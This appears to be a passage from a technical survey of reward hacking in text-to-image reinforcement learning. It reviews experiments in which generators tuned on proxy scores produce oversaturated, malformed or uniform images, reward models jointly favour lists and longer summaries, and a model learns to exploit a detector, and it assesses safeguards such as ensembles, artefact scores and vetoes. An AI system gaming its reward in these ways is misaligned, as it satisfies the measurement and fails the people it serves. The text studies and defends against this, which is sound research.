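The largest possible $\Delta u$ at a given distance is $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. With $\rho=0.6$, human value can't fall if the generator achieves at least 80% of this maximum, because a generator that uses nearly all of its movement to raise the score has little left for changes that people dislike.

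This bound holds for heavy-tailed errors too, because the chi-squared divergence rises sharply when rare images become common. The glitch that produced a KL divergence of 0.013 produces a chi-squared divergence of about 900. But tuning usually penalises the KL divergence, which doesn't give this protection. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

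Stopping early also requires information the proxy can't provide, because its score is still rising when human value peaks. Someone has to look at the images during training, or at least have measured $\rho$ beforehand by asking people about the reference model's output.

### When more scorers help

If several scorers estimate the same human value and make different mistakes, averaging them cancels some of the error. Let $s^2$ be the variance of each scorer's error and $c$ the correlation between any two scorers' errors. The average of $K$ scorers then has the error variance

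$$s^2\left(c+\frac{1-c}{K}\right)$$

Adding scorers shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below $s^2c$. If $c=0.5$, even an unlimited number of scorers reduces the variance no further than two scorers with independent errors would. The table gives the expected gain from choosing the best of 100 images in the earlier mild case, where one scorer correlates 0.6 with human value.

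| Correlation between errors | 1 scorer | 5 scorers | Unlimited scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Eisenstein and colleagues tested averaging the scores of five reward models. Summaries optimised against a single large reward model beat the untuned model's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an average of five models that shared their pretraining, and to 90% with an average of five that had different pretraining. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so all three figures may be too high, but a separate language model also favoured the averages. The order fits the formula, since models with different pretraining should share fewer errors. Image scorers built on CLIP are more like the group with shared pretraining.

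Some errors survived in every group of reward models. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%. Lists made up about 8% of answers in the human data, and people had preferred them no more often than they rejected them. Summaries tuned for quality doubled in length, and those tuned for factual accuracy became shorter and dropped their numbers. All five reward models gave these changes higher scores, so averaging them didn't help. This is probably because the tuned outputs were far from anything in the training data, and the models all extrapolated in the same direction.

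A later paper, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), proves that comparing scorers with each other can't reveal an error they all share, whether there are two, as in the earlier example, or more. It also shows that the amount by which the winning score overstates quality can grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 100 candidates to 10,000 can increase it by about 40%. Tests on real language-model judges also showed that disagreement between them is of limited use as a warning sign when the search becomes larger.

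Measuring the scorers' shared error requires an outside standard, such as human ratings, but that standard is itself noisy. If every scorer is compared with the same rater, that rater's whims look exactly like an error that all the scorers share. Afrin and Shihab therefore use two independent standards. They multiply the errors measured against one by the errors measured against the other and average the products, which cancels the noise of both.

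Adding a new objective differs from averaging several scorers of the same one because it covers something they omit. A safety score is useful next to three beauty scores even if it is no more accurate than they are. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, recommend a varied set of proxies so that a system can satisfy all of them only by doing roughly what people want. The idea is reasonable, but they don't test it, and several proxies can have the same loophole, as happened with the reward models that all encouraged lists.

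## What experiments show when the proxies are optimised

Researchers have seen many of the failures that theory predicts in image generators. Training on one score usually produces recognisable flaws in the pictures, such as garish colours or the same face in every portrait. Several groups have built safeguards, which differ a good deal in how much human effort they require.

### The marks that each score leaves

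In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an open model that both reads and makes images, using three scores. HPS represented beauty and general preference. Grounding DINO, an object detector, rewarded images in which it found the requested objects. ORM, a language model that accepts images, scored whether a picture matched its prompt. They trained on each score alone and on HPS and Grounding DINO together, while tracking eight scores in all.

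Each run raised the score it was trained on and others that measure something similar. Training on HPS also raised the LAION aesthetic score but lowered the scores for prompt match. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM lowered HPS and the aesthetic score. PickScore and VQAScore did not rise consistently in any run. In the run trained on HPS alone, the measurements began to collapse soon after step 1,200 of about 3,000 planned.

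Optimising for HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated, unrealistic colours. Optimising for Grounding DINO or ORM produced simple scenes built around the requested objects, with less variety and realism. All the runs produced malformed objects and bodies, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. These errors are unsurprising when the score comes from an object detector, which can recognise a tennis racket even if it is bent.

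To check whether scorers detect such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one flawed image for the same prompt. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 53% of pairs, and the aesthetic predictor did so in only 42%. ImageReward did best of the existing scorers, at 68% with half credit for ties. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs. For "a wooden table and a fabric hat", Grounding DINO and ORM both gave the clean and the flawed image a perfect 1.0, and HPS scored the flawed one slightly higher. Labelling preference pairs with these scores would often reward the fault or ignore it.

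### Adding a score for artefacts

Hong and colleagues built the missing score from about 200 images, some clean and some flawed. They began by asking Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images, whether a picture contained unrealistic artefacts. A program then collected the images that the model misjudged, had a language model suggest what was wrong with the question, and kept the rewritten questions that worked best. The artefact score is the probability of a "no" as a share of both possible answers:

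$$R_{\text{artefact}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

It reached 80% on the 202 pairs. That figure is too high if the pairs include images that helped to shape the question.

The table shows the scores of the larger Janus-Pro model, with 7 billion parameters, on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require some knowledge. For example, when the prompt is for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, the image should show mooncakes. GPT-4o graded the images from 0 to 1, and the overall grade is weighted 0.7 for match to the prompt, 0.2 for realism and 0.1 for beauty.

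| Scores used in training | Match | Realism | Beauty | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 | 0.469 |
| ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 | 0.485 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 | 0.516 |
| HPS and artefact score | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |
| HPS, Grounding DINO and artefact score | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 | 0.523 |

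Combining HPS with Grounding DINO helped more than the paper suggests in calling the mitigation "partial". The combination beat either one alone on every measure and also beat the untuned model, but the oversaturated colours and malformed objects remained. Adding the artefact score raised realism in every setting but lowered beauty somewhat, probably because GPT-4o grades strong colours as more beautiful.

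The model trained on HPS alone was the only one to get a lower overall grade than the untuned model. On the smaller Janus-Pro model, every kind of training, including HPS alone, raised all three grades. The results are therefore clear evidence that the scores miss malformed objects, but weaker evidence that training on those scores makes pictures worse overall. A second benchmark also used AI judges, so neither benchmark measures how people would rate the trained models' images.

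### Pictures that all look alike

A generator can keep making attractive pictures while losing the ability to make varied ones. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this preference mode collapse. A judge who sees one picture at a time can easily miss it.

The benchmark by Chen and colleagues has 3,200 prompts that specify particular faces, painting styles, arrangements of objects and lighting. One program measures how similar the generated faces are to one another. Another finds which paintings in a collection of real ones the pictures most resemble in style, and estimates how much of the collection they cover. A third compares the positions of objects in several pictures for the same prompt, and a fourth measures how much saturation, brightness and contrast vary. The table shows results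 for FLUX.1-dev. DanceGRPO is a method similar to Flow-GRPO, and D²-Align is the remedy Chen and colleagues propose.

| Training | HPS | Face similarity (lower is better) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO on HPS | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO on HPS | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
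| Flow-GRPO on HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| D²-Align on HPS | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest HPS score but lost three quarters of the style coverage. Adding the CLIP score, which rewards images for matching the prompt, restored face variety to its original level and recovered much of the other lost variety.

People also noticed the loss. Twenty evaluators looked at 80 sets of pictures and chose which of five generators best showed the requested variety. For lighting and tone, they chose the untuned generator 26.7% of the time and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For style, the figures were 18.2% and 8.6%. This is good evidence of reward hacking as defined here, at least for variety, because HPS rose while people preferred the untuned generator's range.

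D²-Align changes the score before training the generator. HPS compares a list of numbers for the image with a list for the prompt, $e$. The method learns a correction $b$ and replaces $e$ with

$$\tilde e = e_- + 1.5\,(e_+ - e_-), \qquad e_\pm = \text{normalise}(e \pm b)$$

which is roughly $e + 2b$ when $b$ is small. The idea came from an experiment with a glossy picture, whose HPS score fell when the researchers added "realistic" to the prompt, bringing it closer to what people thought. A learned $b$ is meant to do the same job without anyone having to find the right word.

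However, it isn't clear that $b$ removes a bias. The program chooses $b$ to maximise the corrected score on the untuned generator's pictures, and uses no human judgements to identify the features HPS overvalues. The correction may therefore work partly by rewarding resemblance to the original output, much as a penalty for departing from the reference model would. The generator also trained for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, although steps in different methods aren't equivalent. Still, D²-Align kept more variety than the Flow-GRPO run that reached the same HPS score of 0.343. In a separate study on 100 ordinary prompts, 20 evaluators chose D²-Align's images as the best of five 48.2% of the time.

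### When one score rises and others fall

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* measures the conflict between scores by tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on the CLIP score alone for 400 steps. CLIP rose by 7.3%, and ICT, which also measures how well the image matches the prompt, rose by 6.2%. However, HPS fell by 2.8%, and HP, which measures quality from the image alone, fell by 4.4%.

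The changes were more uneven than these percentages suggest, because the scores have very different spreads. HP fell by about 0.034. In another run in the same paper, its standard deviation over 50 images for one prompt was below 0.001, so the fall was more than 30 times that spread. CLIP's rise of about 0.02 was smaller than one standard deviation of CLIP.

The paper classes its four scorers as weak or strong by how often they predicted preferences in two datasets. CLIP did so 60.3% of the time, HPS 72.9%, ICT 87.6% and HP 88.5%, and the paper treats the last two as reliable. But ICT, HP and one of the datasets, Pick-High, all come from earlier work with the same first author, Ying Ba. Pick-High ranks the more elaborate image first by rule, and ICT and HP together did worse than PickScore on pairs that people had judged. The gap between the weak and strong scorers is therefore much less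 certain than it looks from the percentages.

### Does each prompt have its own ceiling?

The paper's explanation for reward hacking is that each prompt has its own ceiling, the highest total score that an acceptable image can reach. Many methods minimise

$$C - \sum_k w_k s_k(x)$$

with the same constant $C$ for every prompt. Suppose an acceptable picture of a plain grey wall can reach a CLIP score of 0.25 and one of a fox in snow can reach 0.36. Pushing both towards 0.36 would ruin the wall, since only an unacceptable picture could get there.

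Different prompts have different score ranges, as the researchers show with 50 images for each of 20 prompts. But $C$ can't cause the damage in this formula. It is a constant, so it has no effect on how training changes the generator's weights, and training pushes every total up without limit. A shared target would matter if training stopped on reaching it, as with the loss $(C-\sum_k w_k s_k)^2$. The useful part of the argument is that each prompt should have a point at which training stops.

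The proposed method, PG-OT, supplies such a point by making 50 images per prompt with the untuned generator and taking the upper frontier as the target. Optimal transport then matches the scores of newly made images with points on that frontier so as to minimise the squared distance between them, and training reduces this distance. As written, the formula uses raw scores, so the hidden weights return. ICT varies at least 100 times as much as HP and would dominate the distance unless the program rescales the scores first.

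Prompt-specific targets did little by themselves. When the researchers used them with an ordinary weighted sum, 13.7% of images beat the untuned generator's on all four scores, compared with 13.4% for the best weighted sum with a shared constant.

Removing scorers seems to have mattered more. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compares the current images with examples of how images typically degrade when optimised for each scorer. Images optimised for CLIP, for instance, become blurred and pixelated, while those optimised for HPS become oversaturated and develop vertical stripes. If GPT-4o detects early signs of one of these patterns, the program drops that scorer and returns to an earlier version of the generator. It dropped HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, leaving ICT and HP. With this check, the share of images that improved on all four scores rose from 7.4% to 14.9%. Using the two remaining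 scorers to find new targets during training raised it to 17.1%.

GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases, so it can probably recognise a breakdown. Deciding which scorer caused it is harder. In one example, experts saw a breakdown from step 200 and attributed it to HPS. But between steps 100 and 500, the average HPS score for that prompt fell from 0.256 to 0.224, while ICT rose from 0.78 to 0.87 and HP rose slightly. The two scorers the method relies on therefore gave higher scores to pictures that people considered broken. The least accurate scorer, CLIP, did not fail first and lasted three times as long as HPS.

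### Joint rates and what people chose

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* also proposes two measures that can't be calculated from average scores. The joint domination rate is the share of images that score higher than the untuned generator's on every objective, and the joint collapse rate is the share that score lower on every objective. The last row of the table shows the values expected if the scores were unrelated and training had no effect.

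| Training | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Best weighted sum of four | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| PG-OT | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |
| No effect | 25.0% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

PG-OT did best on all three measures, but only one in six of its images improved on all four scores. Its CLIP score beat the untuned generator's on only 43.6% of prompts. The rates are useful for detecting a fault that raises one score but lowers another, but a fault that raises all four would count as an improvement.

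Ten annotators compared images for prompts from real users. They preferred PG-OT to the untuned generator 76.3% of the time, to training on the weighted sum of four scorers 79.6% of the time, and to training on HP alone 61.3% of the time. The "near 80%" in the paper's abstract is the highest of seven comparisons. If these choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the weighted sum would be preferred to the untuned generator only 45% of the time, making it no better than no training. HP alone would be preferred to the untuned generator 67% of the time, which suggests that training on this one scorer accounts for much of the improvement.

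The margins of error may also be wider than they look. The paper mentions 300 prompts, but all seven published percentages match fractions with a denominator of 93, such as 71/93 and 57/93, which suggests 93 judgements per comparison. If so, the lead over HP alone would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way and would be just large enough to rule out a tie.

### Restraining only the suspicious images

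A penalty for moving away from the reference model slows all learning, including the improvements that people want. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply the penalty only where the training score looks suspicious. For each image in a batch, they calculate the share of the other images that it beats on the training score, $w(s)$, and on two other scorers, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. The suspicion is the difference:

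$$U(x) = w\big(s(x)\big) - \tfrac12\Big[w\big(s_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)\big) + w\big(s_{\text{aesthetic}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

If the training score measures how accurately an image shows the requested words, an image with perfect lettering on a blurred, noisy background might beat 98% of the batch on that score, 40% on ImageReward and 30% on beauty. The gap between the first win rate and the average of the other two is 0.63. A clean image with equally good lettering might beat 98%, 85% and 90%, a gap of about 0.11. Only the first image would be penalised. Because the comparison uses win rates, the scorers' units don't matter.

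He and colleagues found that penalising about 10% of images was enough to prevent reward hacking. Wrongly penalising an image does little harm, since the penalty only slows learning from that image. But like any method that compares scorers, this one misses faults that the scorers share. The aesthetic predictor preferred the malformed image in more than half of Hong and colleagues' pairs.

Like BalancedDPO, *GARDO* periodically updates the reference model. Under the usual penalty, two images with equal scores keep the same relative probability that they had in the reference model. If the original generator made one of them 100 times less often than the other, the optimal tuned generator will too, however good the image is. Updating the reference model removes this limit.

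To preserve variety, the method gives extra credit to images that are both good and unlike the rest of the batch. In a toy problem with several separate high-scoring regions, ordinary reinforcement learning hardly raised the score with a strong penalty and collapsed onto a few regions with a weak one. With the credit for variety, training found all the regions, including one the original model rarely reached. He and colleagues report similar benefits for images, measured by scores not used in training.

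### Gates and vetoes

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report the largest test with human voters in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They work with Arena, a website where visitors compare images from two unnamed generators and vote. They trained their preference score on about 5 million of those votes, so the test shows what happens when a proxy has far more human data than usual, not whether a proxy can replace human choices.

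Even that score failed when used alone. Training FLUX.2-dev, a newer open generator, on it kept raising the score, but the tuned generator's images never won more than 50.7% of comparisons with the untuned generator's. With PickScore instead, the win rate stayed below 50% throughout. Gemini 3.5 Flash, rather than people, judged the images, and it also found that in both runs they left out more and more of what the prompt had requested.

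The recipe therefore adds two checklist scores. Before training, a language model turns each prompt into about 18 yes-or-no questions about whether the image contains what was requested. A second set covers whether the image avoids things the user wouldn't want. During training, a model that accepts images answers both sets, and each score is the share of "yes" answers in its set.

The program standardises the preference score and both checklist scores separately, as GDPO does, and adds them with equal weights. It also applies two kinds of rule:

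- **Gates** switch a score on only where it makes sense. For "cat in red moccasins", a background full of flowers is a reasonable choice, so the score for unwanted additions is off. For a spaceship "with no background", it is on. A language model classed about 31% of prompts as strict enough to need it.
- **Vetoes** deal with known tricks. If an image contains garbled text, or looks like a photograph when the user asked for a storybook illustration, it loses any positive preference score.

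Let $z$ be the standardised preference score and let $v$ be 1 if a detector finds a trick and 0 otherwise. The score that enters the sum is

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

If an image contains garbled text, a preference score of 1.2 is reduced to 0, while a score of −0.8 stays the same. Images get no bonus for being free of tricks, so the generator is not rewarded for optimising the detector's output.

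The table shows how often Gemini preferred each version of FLUX.2-dev to the untuned one on 1,000 prompts. Most figures have a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

| Training | With Arena's preference score | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score alone | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Plus requested content | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Plus unwanted additions, on every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| Plus unwanted additions, on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |
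| Plus vetoes | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Detectors as an added score, without vetoes | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Average of the two models with and without vetoes | 66.0% | 62.6% |

Gating the score for unwanted additions clearly helped. Adding the detectors' outputs as another score did serious damage, which supports the idea that a model can learn to exploit a detector too. The vetoes avoided that damage but didn't raise the win rate. Their benefit came from averaging the weights of the models trained with and without them, because the two models failed on different prompts. These experiments didn't test the standardisation separately.

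The figures are also slightly optimistic, because the researchers used the same prompts to pick the best of five checkpoints. With the checkpoints already chosen, the averaged model won 60.1% of the time on 791 prompts from another benchmark.

Arena's visitors then voted without knowing which generator had made which image. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 ± 14 points to 1,202 ± 13, and Ideogram-4, another open generator, rose from 1,204 ± 4 to 1,224 ± 13. On this kind of scale, a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons, and a 20-point lead about 53%. If the margins are independent 95% intervals, the 95% interval for the gain is 50 to 88 points for FLUX.2-dev and 6 to 33 for Ideogram-4.

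People do seem to prefer the tuned generators, but the votes provide little evidence about the effect of vetoes. FLUX.2-dev had gained 57.5 of its 69 points before Ban and colleagues added vetoes, and the Ideogram-4 version had none. The researchers also belong to the company that runs the leaderboard, and the same website supplied the votes for both training and the final evaluation. The result shows that the method suits Arena's voters. It would be more convincing if an outside group repeated it with different people and more than one training run for each model.

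### How much each safeguard asks of people

All of these methods use scorers that already contain human choices. The table compares the new judgement that each one needs.

| Safeguard | What it adds | New human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact score | one carefully worded question for a model that accepts images | about 200 images, labelled clean or flawed |
| D²-Align | a learned correction to HPS | none |
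| PG-OT | 50 images per prompt and regular checks by GPT-4o | examples of how each scorer's images break down |
| *GARDO* | two more scorers | none |
| Arena recipe | checklists, gates and vetoes | a search for new tricks, plus 5 million votes if it uses Arena's own score |

The 5 million votes helped less than one might expect. Before any vetoes, the win rate according to Gemini was 53.7% with 10,000 votes behind the preference score, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. PickScore, which needed no new votes, reached 58.1% in the same recipe. A second AI judge, GPT-5.4, gave the PickScore version a higher win rate (61.1%) than the version that used all of Arena's votes (56.1%). Making better use of an existing score may therefore help more than collecting more votes.

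A few hundred examples chosen for a particular fault can teach a program something missing from a large preference dataset. Hong and colleagues needed about 200 images to catch malformed objects that most scorers missed. Ban and colleagues found garbled text and the drift towards photographs by examining 205 cases where their first tuned model did badly.

The drawback is that someone has to check for faults again whenever the generator changes. On Ideogram-4, training damaged the model's ability to render text, one of its strengths, so Ban and colleagues had to add a separate score for text accuracy. *GARDO* and D²-Align avoid this work, but neither can detect a fault that all its scorers rate highly.
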